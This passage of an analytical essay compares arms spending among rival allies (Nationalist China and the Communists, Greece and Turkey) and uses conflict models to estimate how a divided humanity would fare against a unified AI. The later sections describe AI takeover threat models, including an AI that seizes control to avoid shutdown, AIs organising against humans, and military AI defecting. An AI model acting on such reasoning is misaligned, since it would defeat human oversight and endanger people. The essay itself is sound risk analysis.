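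The best-known clash came in January 1941. The Nationalists had set a deadline for the New Fourth Army, a Communist force, to move north of the Yangtze River. *The South Anhui Incident* (2011) recounts that Nationalist troops crushed one column just after it missed the deadline. The Communist leadership also wanted the column in the north, but the column's leader, Xiang Ying, did not want to give up his independent base. Xiang favoured closer cooperation with the Nationalists than Communists elsewhere did, so the Nationalists had attacked one of the partners least hostile to the alliance. EBSCO, a reference publisher, puts the number of Communist troops killed at about 3,000.

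The government then formally disbanded the New Fourth Army, with little effect. In November 1943 the American dispatch *The Ambassador in China (Gauss) to the Secretary of State* relayed an estimate that it had 120,000 men. It was better equipped than the main Communist army because it had captured more weapons from the Japanese and their Chinese auxiliaries.

The blockade tied up far more troops than the fighting did. Ballantine, in *Memorandum by the Deputy Director of the Office of Far Eastern Affairs*, told his superiors at the US State Department that possibly more than 400,000 central government troops were around the base area. American military observers thought the military situation did not justify so many.

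That was between 11 and 17 percent of the Chinese army, depending on the estimate of the army's size. A wartime assessment reproduced by History Commons counts 3.8 million men, including 2.9 million front-line troops. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum by the United States Chiefs of Staff* (1943) lists the number and average size of divisions and brigades, which imply a total of about 2.4 million men.

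These percentages count all soldiers equally, though the blockading force included some of China's best-trained and best-equipped troops. The Chiefs of Staff believed that at most a fifth of the army, or about 480,000 men, could sustain even defensive operations, and only with air support. If half of the blockading force belonged to that fifth, the blockade was using about 42 percent of the army's effective strength. The half is only an assumption, but it shows how much a headcount could understate the blockade's use of effective troops.

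The Communists also had troops tied down. In an earlier dispatch, Gauss cited Nationalist sources who put 30,000 of the Communists' 200,000 regular soldiers in the main base area. The Communists claimed to have 500,000 regulars, and Gauss thought the true number was in between. According to *1944*, a history of the Nationalists' decline, the blockade kept some 90,000 Communist soldiers out of the war with Japan. The Communist share was therefore probably similar to the Nationalist one, at 15 percent if 30,000 of 200,000 soldiers were tied down and 18 percent if 90,000 of 500,000 were.

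*1944* also puts the blockading force at about 400,000, but this is weak confirmation because the number may well come from the same American reports. American officials wanted China to fight Japan harder, so they had some reason to emphasise troops that were not fighting Japan.

The report that Gauss forwarded estimated that in an open civil war the Communists could muster 600,000 men and the government would need at least a million to oppose them. That was more than twice the number the government was using to contain them, and about 42 percent of the army as the Chiefs of Staff counted it.

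The Chinese government was also preparing for the end of the war. The Communists were well placed to occupy north China if the Japanese withdrew, and Gauss suggested that the government was moving troops towards them partly to prevent this. Some players in the experiments by Ke and colleagues held back against a common opponent for a similar reason.

How much this weakened the war effort against Japan is uncertain. Ballantine thought both the government and the Communist troops could be more useful on active fronts. But the Chiefs of Staff attributed China's military weakness mainly to lost farmland and industry, isolation from outside supplies and exhaustion. Many units were malnourished, and moving them to another front would not have solved that. However, Japan's surplus troops in central China were its first reserve for other fronts. More pressure from the Chinese army might have kept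 them there, which would have helped China's allies even if the army recovered little territory.

The force also had purposes other than containing the Communists. Ballantine noted that the government considered the northwest strategically important and had the Soviet Union and Japan in mind as well. The Communists' operations are just as hard to classify. In *Resistance and Revolution in China*, Kataoka (1974) asks how far their war of resistance against Japan was also a revolutionary war. If a guerrilla unit drove out a Japanese garrison and then organised the villages under Communist rule, its arms served both the war against Japan and the Communists' contest with the government.

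### Greece and Turkey inside NATO

Greece and Turkey joined NATO in 1952, when the Soviet Union was their common enemy. They soon quarrelled over Cyprus, and later over the Aegean Sea and its airspace. After Turkey invaded Cyprus in 1974, Greece withdrew its forces from NATO's integrated command for six years. Turkey created a new army on its Aegean coast that it did not assign to NATO.

Greek and Turkish defence budgets are a less direct measure of rivalry than China's blockade, because they don't separate out spending against the other country. Researchers usually compare them with the budgets of other NATO members instead. In the 1964 figures that Olson and Zeckhauser used, Turkey spent 5.8 percent of its national product on defence and Greece 4.2 percent, while the average across the 14 members was 5.1 percent. That comparison shows no clear effect of the rivalry, even though violence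 had broken out on Cyprus the previous December. But smaller members tended to spend a smaller share, and both countries ranked higher in defence burden than in economic size. Greece had the twelfth-largest economy and the ninth-heaviest burden, and Turkey had the tenth-largest economy and the fifth-heaviest burden.

The gap was much wider by the early 1980s. Greece spent roughly 5 to 7 percent of its output on defence, depending on how output is measured, and Turkey spent roughly 4 to 5 percent. NATO's European members together spent between 3 and 4 percent. If Greece would have spent the European average without the rivalry, the rivalry cost it two or three percent of its output, or about two fifths of its defence budget. Turkey's excess was smaller and easier to explain without the rivalry, because Turkey also bordered the Soviet Union.

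Econometric studies have tested whether each country's spending responded to the other's. Some found an arms race, while others found no stable link. American aid, military coups and the Soviet threat also affected both budgets, and a few decades of annual figures are not enough to separate their effects from the rivalry's.

Even a clear finding that allies did not respond to each other's arms spending would not show that they spent little on their rivalry. In the basic model, all arms spending is due to rivalry, yet when two parties are equal, a small change in one's usual spending hardly affects the other's best choice. A study of their budgets could therefore find almost no reaction between them.

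Comparing a country with the average can also mislead, because the average changes. SIPRI (2026), an institute in Stockholm that tracks military spending, reports that Greece spent 2.6 percent of its output on its military in 2016 and 3.0 percent in 2025. Twelve other European NATO members among the world's 40 largest military spenders averaged about 1.4 percent in 2016 and 2.5 percent in 2025, giving each country equal weight. The gap shrank from about 1.2 percentage points to 0.5, even though Greece's share rose, because the others had rearmed. They did so largely because of Russia's war in Ukraine and doubts about American protection.

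Türkiye's spending fell from 2.0 to 1.9 percent over the same period. SIPRI attributes the spending's recent growth in real terms mainly to investment in the country's arms industry, and also to operations in Iraq, Somalia and Syria. Some of the weapons this industry makes could be used against Greece, but that is not enough to count their cost as spending on the rivalry.

Krebs (1999), in *Perverse Institutionalism*, argues that NATO membership intensified the conflict between Greece and Turkey. With the alliance protecting them from the Soviet Union, the two were free to concentrate on each other, and the weapons they received as members made both more dangerous. In the models' terms, free-riding on the common defence freed resources for arming against each other. Others also paid much of the cost. SIPRI counts military aid as the donor's spending, so its figures for Greece and Turkey understate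 what went into their forces.

Brenner, in *Military Coalitions in War and Peace*, takes a more favourable view of NATO, concluding that it could not resolve the conflict between Greece and Turkey but contained it in the long term, partly through the skill of its secretaries general and senior commanders. The two views are compatible, since an alliance can give its members the means to pursue a quarrel and still stop them from going to war over it. Krebs's argument is harder to establish because it depends on what would have happened outside NATO. Cyprus would probably have divided the two countries anyway once British rule there was challenged. Without American protection, they might have been too worried about the Soviet Union to pursue the dispute, or they might have fought over it sooner.

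### What the world spends

The world spent $2,887 billion on its militaries in 2025, according to SIPRI. That was 2.5 percent of world output, the highest share since 2009. In a sense, all of this could be counted as spending on rivalry within humanity, since humanity has no outside enemy.

But the figure includes more than what states spend on arming against each other. SIPRI also counts soldiers' pensions, peacekeeping, and paramilitary forces if they are trained and equipped for military operations. Some of the spending is for conflicts at home. Nigeria, for example, increased its spending by 55 percent in 2025 because of insurgencies and extremist violence. Official estimates may also omit some spending on intelligence, the long-term care of veterans, and military research that is nominally civilian, as Skaperdas and Vaidya (2026) point out in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*.

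An annual budget also does not measure the force that deters an opponent. Warheads and warships from earlier decades still deter, and keeping them costs much less than building them did, so a modest budget may support a very dangerous arsenal.

Above all, states did not choose this level of spending while facing a common enemy. Such an enemy might lead them to spend less on guarding against each other, as in the models with a group cohesion effect, or more if they expected to fight over what remained afterwards. The 2.5 percent figure also averages very different situations. China spent 1.7 percent of its output and the United States 3.1 percent, while Ukraine, fighting for its survival, spent 40 percent and needed 52 billion dollars from its partners to support its state budget.

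Ukraine's share is close to the 37.5 percent that united allies spend in the example with two blocs and an adversary. The models' levels of arming look much more like those of a country in an all-out war than those of states at peace, even states that distrust each other.

Military budgets also exclude most of the damage when conflict breaks out. Skaperdas and Vaidya collect estimates of this wider cost:

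| Study | What it measures | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Blomberg and Hess | Welfare cost of conflict, averaged over many countries and thirty years | 8% of consumption |
| Blomberg and Hess | The same, for many low-income countries | About half of consumption |
| Benmelech and Monteiro | Cumulative loss in the ten years after a war begins | 13% of GDP, or 20% for civil wars |
| Bove and colleagues | Average effect of a civil war | 9.1% of GDP |
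| Costalli and colleagues | Average annual effect of a civil war | 17.5% of GDP per person |
| Stiglitz and Bilmes | Cost to the United States alone of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan | 4 to 6 trillion dollars |

The last figure is a total, which Skaperdas and Vaidya convert into a permanent annual cost of between 1.25 and 2 percent of American output, using an interest rate of 5 percent. They compare such costs with the inefficiencies that economists usually study, which are 0.5 to 2.5 percent of GDP for taxation and at most 0.2 percent for trade barriers.

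These estimates cannot be added to the 2.5 percent, because some of them already include military spending. The estimates for civil wars vary by a factor of two. This is partly because researchers have to guess how each country would have done without a war, and partly because poor countries with weak governments are more likely to have civil wars. Some countries recover well. Twenty-five years after the American bombing of Vietnam, researchers found no difference in poverty between heavily bombed districts and others.

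Still, the estimates suggest that a fight usually costs far more than peacetime arms. If rival blocs spent only 2 or 3 percent of their resources on guarding against each other but had a substantial chance of fighting, most of the expected cost of their rivalry would come from the fight.

### Why the models predict so much more

The models overstate both internal and external arming, so it is fairer to compare their ratio. In the extension of Münster's model to two equal blocs and an adversary, this ratio is 2a/b, where a is the decisiveness of the contest between the blocs and b is that of the contest with the adversary.

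| | Internal arms for each unit of external arms |
|---|---|
| Model, with both contests equally decisive | 2 |
| Model, with the internal contest a tenth as decisive | 0.2 |
| Nationalist China, by number of troops | 0.12 to 0.20 |
| Nationalist China, if half the blockading force was among the effective fifth of the army | 0.7 |
| Greece in the early 1980s, if its whole excess over a European average of 3.5 percent was due to Turkey | 0.6 to 0.9 |

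These figures fit the model if contests between allies were less than half as decisive as the contest with the enemy, and perhaps only a tenth as decisive. The comparison is rough because the model assumes equal blocs, whereas the Nationalists were much stronger than the Communists, and because it measures resources instead of soldiers. For Greece, the ratio also treats the European average as a country's normal contribution to the common defence, but free-riding would have lowered that average.

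The dual-use model of Niou and Zeigler is harder to test because nobody knows what chance of collapse Greek and Turkish planners had in mind. The model predicts that an even chance of collapse raises the allies' arms by 16.7 percent of their resources, far above the Greek excess of two or three percent. Scaling the prediction down to match the Greek figure implies a chance of less than one in ten. That is plausible for two members of NATO, but it doesn't test the model, because the chance was chosen to fit the spending.

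The basic model predicts more arms spending than countries actually do, probably partly because it assumes that all output can be captured. If only a fraction c of everyone's output can be captured and decisiveness is 1, two equal parties each spend c/2 of their resources on arms, and a large number of equal parties each spend nearly c. World military spending of 2.5 percent would therefore fit the model if between 2.5 and 5 percent of output could be captured.

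Limited stakes seem a more natural explanation for low spending than low decisiveness. If two parties with everything at stake spent only 2.5 percent, decisiveness would have to be about 0.026. A party with twice its opponent's arms would win only 50.4 percent of the time, which is hard to reconcile with any war. Greece and Turkey were arguing over an island, a seabed and some airspace, and neither expected to take over the other's economy. The Nationalists and Communists were competing for all of China, and they devoted a larger share of their strength to the rivalry than the world's average military budget might suggest.

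But the Chinese case shows that high stakes alone do not produce the models' levels of arming either. The Nationalists could feed and move only so many troops, and Japan occupied the country's most productive areas. They also depended on outside help, and in 1944 the American government began to press them to end the blockade. NATO put similar pressure on Greece and Turkey. The models leave out such patrons, and allies without one might arm more heavily against each other.

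Counting the arms and soldiers directed at an ally misses some of the harm to the common defence. Greece's absence from NATO's command weakened that defence without adding to Greece's military budget. In China, the Nationalists and the Communists each had reason to avoid heavy losses against Japan that would leave them exposed to the other, so even troops at the front may have done less than they could.

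### What these cases leave open

China, Greece and Turkey attract attention because their rivalries were severe. Niou and Zeigler cite research that found 135 militarised conflicts between allied states from 1816 to 2001. Most were far less famous than these rivalries, and many other allies never threatened each other. Typical allies therefore probably spend less on guarding against each other than these three did.

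The opposite bias is also possible. Two groups that would have to spend most of their resources guarding against each other may never form an alliance, or their alliance may collapse before anyone can measure that spending. The measured cases would then exclude the worst rivalries. With so few cases, we can't tell which bias is larger, so neither the Chinese nor the Greek figure can serve as an average for allies.

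The estimates are also uncertain because some forces can guard against both an ally and other threats. If a third of the troops around the Communist base area would have been there anyway to guard against Japan or the Soviet Union, the share that the Nationalists withheld falls from 17 to 11 percent on the smaller estimate of the army. If some of the troops elsewhere were also there to watch the Communists, the share rises. Greece could have spent almost nothing on guarding against Turkey, if its planners would have bought the same aircraft and ships to face the Warsaw Pact, or more than two fifths of the budget, if some of the forces it assigned to NATO were really meant for Turkey. Better accounts would not remove this uncertainty, because a government may not decide until a crisis where to send forces that can serve either purpose.

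## How much a divided humanity would spend on itself when facing a unified AI

Suppose people control 99 percent of the world's resources and an AI with different goals controls the other 1 percent. They could divide into 99 groups of people, each with as much as the AI. If each group can do anything the AI can do to gain influence, each should end up with as much influence as the AI, so people should keep 99 percent of the total. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Paul Christiano named this argument's premise, that a group of people could copy any strategy available to an AI with similar resources.

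The argument is about shares, which add up to 100 percent however much the groups waste on fighting each other. In the basic guns-versus-butter model, if 99 people and one AI are equally matched, each has a 1 percent chance of winning, so the people win 99 percent of the time. But the parties put 99 percent of all resources into arms, and the people can expect to end up with only 1 percent of the initial resources. If the people acted as one, they would put only about 9 percent of their resources into arms. Their chance of winning would fall to 90 percent, but they could expect to end up with 81 percent of the initial resources.

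An AI might avoid this waste more easily than people can. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, point out that even millions of copies of one system could act as a single decision-maker if they shared the same goals and could coordinate.

### Existing models of conflict between people and AI

Most formal work on this kind of conflict treats humanity as one player. In Salib and Goldstein's model, humans and AIs each choose whether to attack or ignore the other. Each side gets a payoff of 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do, while a lone attacker gets 5,000 and its victim gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. The model leaves out how much each side arms, and because it has only one human player, it can't represent rivalry among humans. Salib and Goldstein's reasoning does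 include a division among humans, though, since a company that shuts down a misaligned AI (one whose goals differ from its owner's) gets the benefit, while the AI might retaliate against anyone it expects to side with the company.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein asks why the two sides might fail to reach a settlement that would spare them the losses of war. Humanity is again a single party, but Goldstein considers how AIs could organise. They might pool money, punish defectors with cyberattacks and eventually tax each other to pay for a common police force. They might also fight without any government, as rebels do in civil wars.

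*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models one AI and one human authority and leaves rival human factions to future work. Saklakov expects that a faction afraid of its rivals might try to win over the AI or build its own.

In other models the humans are divided, but the AI is not a player. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) consider two states that could race to build superintelligent AI, which might escape their control. They argue that each state would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. The payoffs they print don't quite fit this argument, because they make holding back the better choice even if the other state races. Katzke and Futerman evidently meant to swap the payoffs for the two outcomes in which only one state races. With that change, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more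 than a one-in-nine chance that the other will.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives each of two rival economies a payoff equal to its own AI capability minus ψ times the other's, where ψ measures rivalry. Alignment work, which tries to make AI pursue its developers' goals, slows the growth of capability, so both economies cut it to the minimum. They would cut it just as far without rivalry (ψ = 0), because neither controls the other's capability and the payoff includes no penalty for misalignment.

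No published guns-versus-butter model appears to include both human blocs that arm against each other and an AI that chooses its own arms. This gap is less surprising given that economists have written little about existential risk from AI, as Thompson (2026) observes in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*. Any estimate therefore has to borrow from models of human alliances.

### The estimates side by side

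The table applies the earlier models to two human blocs and an AI that each hold a third of all resources. The dual-use columns come from Niou and Zeigler's model, in which the alliance may collapse into a three-way fight. The separate-arms columns come from the extension of Münster's model, where *a* is the decisiveness of the contest between the blocs. The contest with the AI always has a decisiveness of 1.

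| | United | Dual-use arms, 1 in 4 chance of collapse | Dual-use arms, even chance of collapse | Separate arms, a = 0.1 | Separate arms, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms due to rivalry, as a fraction of the blocs' resources | 0% | 7.9% | 16.7% | 7.1% | 50% |
| Arms that work against the AI, as a fraction of the blocs' resources | 37.5% | 37.5% | 46.3% | 35.7% | 25% |
| Blocs' odds, if the AI adjusts its arms | 50% | 50% | 56% | 50% | 50% |
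| Blocs' odds, if the AI's arms stay at a quarter of all resources | 50% | 50% | 55% | 49% | 41% |
| What the blocs together expect to end up with, if the AI adjusts, as a fraction of all resources | 25.0% | 25.0% | 24.7% | 23.8% | 16.7% |

For dual-use arms, the first row shows how much more the blocs arm than they would with no risk of collapse. The second row includes those extra arms, so adding the two rows would count them twice. The separate-arms model also has no free-riding.

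In the table, the rivalry share ranges from 7 to 50 percent, but the historical cases help narrow the range. The ratio of internal to external arms in Nationalist China and Cold War Greece ranged from 0.12 to 0.9, which implies that *a* was between 0.06 and 0.45. Blocs with that level of insecurity would spend 4 to 28 percent of their resources guarding against each other. If the AI kept its arms at a quarter of all resources, their odds would be between 49 and 45 percent, compared with 50 percent for a united humanity.

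This is probably the best estimate the models and the historical record can support, but it rests on two rivalries, neither of which involved AI. It also assumes an all-out contest, in which a united humanity would spend 37.5 percent of its resources on arms. If the blocs put only 10 percent of their resources into external arms, the same ratios would imply a rivalry share of 1 to 9 percent.

### More blocs and a stronger or weaker AI

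The next table covers the case of separate arms, with different numbers of blocs and levels of AI resources. Each cell gives the rivalry share, then the blocs' odds if the AI adjusts its arms.

| | AI has 10% of all resources | AI has 33% | AI has 50% | AI has 67% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United | 0%; odds 68% | 0%; odds 50% | 0%; odds 50% | 0%; odds 50% |
| Two blocs, a = 0.1 | 7%; odds 67% | 7%; odds 50% | 10%; odds 50% | 14%; odds 50% |
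| Three blocs, a = 0.1 | 13%; odds 66% | 14%; odds 50% | 18%; odds 50% | 27%; odds 50% |
| Two blocs, a = 1 | 42%; odds 60% | 50%; odds 50% | 67%; odds 50% | 62%*; odds 40% |
| Three blocs, a = 1 | 58%; odds 54% | 75%; odds 50% | 78%*; odds 43% | 75%*; odds 33% |

\* The blocs put everything into arms and produce nothing.

The ordinary formulas fail at both ends of the table. When the AI has only 10 percent of all resources, they give it an arms budget larger than its total resources. If the AI's share of all resources, R, is below a quarter, a united humanity's chance of winning is instead 1 − √R. Against two blocs with *a* at 1, the AI reaches this limit only if its share is below a sixth.

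At the other end, the blocs run out first. With k blocs, this happens when

a(k − 1) > (3/2 − 2R) / R

The limit is 2.5 when the AI has a third of all resources, 1 when it has half, and zero when it has three quarters. Two blocs with *a* at 1 are therefore exactly at the limit when the AI has half. When it has three quarters, even a united humanity would have nothing left for production. The starred figures come from solving the model again with the blocs' spending capped at what they own. In those cases the AI no longer cuts its arms spending enough to keep the odds even.

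If *a* is 0.1, these changes make little difference to the odds. Three blocs facing an AI with two thirds of all resources would spend 27 percent of their own resources guarding against each other, and the odds would still be even. If *a* is 1, each additional bloc makes humanity's odds much worse.

Niou and Zeigler's model has only two allies, but the same steps work for k equal blocs, all of which fight each other if the alliance collapses. The blocs' odds become

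[1 + (k − 1)K] / (k + 1)

where K is again the fraction of all resources that a bloc can expect arms to distribute. Their combined arms are the square of this number. If the AI has a third of all resources and collapse is as likely as not, rivalry adds 25 percentage points to the fraction of resources that three blocs spend on arms, compared with 17 points for two. Their odds rise from 56 to 58 percent. But when K is one half, the odds are 50 percent for any number of blocs. The level of distrust that exactly offsets free-riding is therefore the same for two blocs as for ten.

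With two blocs and an even chance of collapse, the dual-use formulas apply only if the AI has between about 25 and 63 percent of all resources. All of these models also become less useful as the AI gets stronger, even before anyone runs out of resources. Salib and Goldstein limit their model to AI that is powerful enough to resist human control but would run a serious risk in an all-out conflict. Goldstein compares a far stronger AI dealing with humanity to people stepping on ant-hills.

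### Which arms would work against an AI

Some arms that best protect states from each other might do little against an AI. Goldstein notes that AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory. A nuclear missile that deters a state by threatening its cities might therefore not deter an AI, although it could still destroy a data centre. Nuclear forces are probably closer to separate arms than their destructive power suggests.

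Drones are more flexible. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) describes militaries trying to use cheap drones, often guided by fairly simple AI models, to destroy tanks, air defences and even aircraft carriers that cost far more. Such drones are very useful against a partner with a few expensive weapons. They would help against an AI only if it depended on factories, power lines or machines that the blocs could find.

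Computing power is close to fully dual-use, since its owner can switch chips from one job to another within hours. In cybersecurity, repairing a flaw in widely used software protects a bloc from both its partner and the AI. But a bloc that keeps the flaw secret so that it can break into its partner's systems weakens the common defence, because it leaves those systems, and probably its own, open to the AI as well.

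Spending also doesn't reflect measures that work only if everyone takes part. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation argues, in an analysis cited by Salib and Goldstein, that stopping a rogue AI might require shutting down the global internet. A single bloc that stayed online, perhaps because it feared being the only one to disconnect, could defeat the attempt without buying any arms.

### How secure the blocs are against each other

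The internal decisiveness, *a*, depends largely on whether one bloc could disarm another by striking first. Katzke and Futerman cite a 1990 joint statement in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to prioritize weapons that could survive a first strike. If each bloc is confident that enough of its nuclear weapons would survive, an advantage in other arms is worth less, and *a* is low.

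Superintelligent AI could change this by making it possible to find or disable those weapons. Katzke and Futerman argue that the advantage would be decisive only if AI improved very rapidly, because other states could otherwise keep up or intervene in time. They also cite a war game in which states that fell behind in the race regularly resorted to direct military conflict.

The same progress that produces a dangerous AI could therefore raise *a* and make the blocs much more afraid of each other. Two warning signs would be doubts about whether submarines and mobile missiles can stay hidden and a widening gap between the leading states' AI systems. If the blocs did become more afraid, the historical estimates would be too low, because neither China nor Greece faced a partner that might suddenly become unbeatable.

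### Whether the AI would respond to human weakness

In the models, the odds stay even because the AI wants human output, so it arms less when rivalry among humans leaves less to capture. One of Thompson's scenarios offers some support for this. In it, a single superintelligent AI has people completely in its power and wants what they produce. If it is patient, it takes only part of their output, because taking more would make them less productive and leave less to take later. Such an AI would have reason to care if its subjects wasted resources fighting each other.

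In Saklakov's model, an AI receives a reward of 1 each period, but people may shut it down permanently. It can prevent this by taking over, which always succeeds but requires a one-time sacrifice of reward. If the AI discounts future rewards by 1 percent per period and faces a 1 percent chance of shutdown each period, it will take over when that sacrifice is below about 49.

If human rivalry made people half as likely to shut the AI down, the AI would take over only if the cost of doing so were below about 32. But rivalry would probably also lower that cost, since the AI would face less organised resistance. In Saklakov's model, a divided humanity is therefore safer only if rivalry reduces the threat to the AI by more than it reduces the cost of a takeover.

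An AI might also care only about winning and have no use for human output or its own. It would then put all its resources into arms. If the AI and each of two human blocs held a third of all resources, humanity would win 42 percent of the time if united, 41 percent if divided with *a* at 0.1, and 33 percent if divided with *a* at 1. In the last case the rivalry share would fall from 50 to 37.5 percent, but the rivalry would do more harm because the AI would not respond to it by disarming. The even odds in the main table are therefore too optimistic for a conflict with this kind of AI.

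### When survival is at stake

If an AI might kill everyone, rival blocs share an interest in survival that they cannot divide between them. Katzke and Futerman quote the political scientist Nathan Sears, who argues that a threat to humanity's survival is also a threat to every nation's survival. They reply that a state may still give priority to the threat from its rival. In their example, the United States sees a 10 percent chance that its own superintelligent AI would escape control. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control of its own, so it goes ahead.

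The example depends on treating Chinese dominance as no better than human extinction. If a Chinese system also had a 10 percent chance of escaping control, the United States would do better to hold back as long as it considered extinction more than 2.25 times as bad as Chinese dominance. Many governments would presumably accept that ratio if they believed the probabilities, but they might well disagree about those.

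The model with separate arms can also include survival. Suppose each of two blocs values its own survival as much as all the resources it starts with, and both survive if they beat the AI. If the AI's arms stay at a quarter of all resources and *a* is 1, adding survival cuts the rivalry share from 43 to 30 percent. Rivalry then lowers the blocs' chance of beating the AI from 61 to 59 percent, compared with a drop from 50 to 41 percent when the model leaves survival out.

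The blocs pay for most of the arms that protect their survival by cutting butter and internal arms. This reduces the harm from rivalry only if each bloc expects its partner to spare it after victory. If a bloc expects its partner to destroy it, internal arms also protect its survival, and it has no reason to cut them.

### Learning of the threat too late

Goldstein argues that AI capabilities are very hard to measure and may increase suddenly, so the blocs might not recognise the threat until it is too late to change their spending. They would then have to fight the AI with arms they had bought to use against each other.

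Suppose two blocs with equal resources have prepared only for each other. They put 9 percent of their resources into arms if they are less suspicious (*a* = 0.1) and 50 percent if they are more suspicious (*a* = 1). Then an AI appears with half the blocs' combined resources, and its arms amount to a quarter of all resources, including its own. If the blocs' arms are half as effective against the AI as against each other, the less suspicious blocs win 11 percent of the time and the more suspicious ones 40 percent. If the arms are equally effective against both, the figures are 20 and 57 percent.

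The blocs' earlier rivalry therefore looks useful if the AI attacks by surprise, provided that the arms they built can be used against it. If none of them can, the blocs are certain to lose under the ratio form, however much they have spent. Preparing for an AI in advance would be much cheaper than relying on blocs that distrust each other to build the right weapons by accident, but governments would have to pay for it before they were sure of the threat.

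### If the AI side is also divided

The assumption of a unified AI may be wrong. Salib and Goldstein think it plausible that the first human-level AI would discourage investment in others and leave only one important AI actor. But they note that if two rival groups each built an AI that served only that group's interests, the AIs would be in conflict too. The contest would then be an ordinary human rivalry with more powerful weapons.

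If several AIs opposed humanity, they would also have to guard against each other. Suppose the AI side had half of all resources and *a* were 1. Humanity and the AI side would then have even odds whether the AI side was one AI or two. But two human blocs would spend 67 percent of their resources on guarding against each other if they faced a unified AI, and 50 percent if they faced two equal and equally suspicious AIs, which is Münster's example of two alliances with two members each. The share would be lower against two AIs because their infighting would leave less output for the blocs to fight over.

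Thompson also finds that people benefit if they can move between territories controlled by rival AIs, because each AI then has a reason to take less from them so that they don't leave. Saklakov is less optimistic, because an AI might attack people early to gain an advantage over another AI. Dividing the AI side would probably reduce the share that people spend arming against each other, but it could also make the conflict start sooner.

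### When the arms depend on AI

Blocs that use AI to run their armed forces might be buying weapons that the AI could use against them. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that human conflicts could lead governments to put poorly aligned AI into military command, logistics and intelligence, because conflict makes delay more harmful. Conflict could also make them more cautious, since an unpredictable system can fail disastrously in a war. The paper leaves open whether conflict would add much to the pressure that competition over AI already creates.

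AI advisers might also make the rivalry worse. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes experiments in which AI agents ran eight simulated countries and quickly began arms races, even from neutral starting conditions. Those agents used language models that are now well out of date, and current models may behave differently. If they behave the same way, blocs that rely on them would spend more guarding against each other than their human leaders would have chosen.

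By a rough calculation, defections to the AI would hurt rival blocs more than a united humanity, because the AI would also gain weapons that the blocs had never intended to use against it. Suppose a tenth of humanity's arms, including any the blocs aimed at each other, went over to an AI whose own arms were a quarter of all resources. With humanity's spending held fixed, a united humanity's chance of winning would fall from 50 to 45 percent. For two blocs with *a* at 1, it would fall from 41 to 34 percent.

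If the rivalry also led the blocs to cut corners on safety, so that a fifth of their arms defected, their chance of winning would drop to 29 percent. Nobody knows how likely such defections are, but in this example they would lower the blocs' chance of winning by 12 percentage points, more than the 9 points lost to spending on rivalry.
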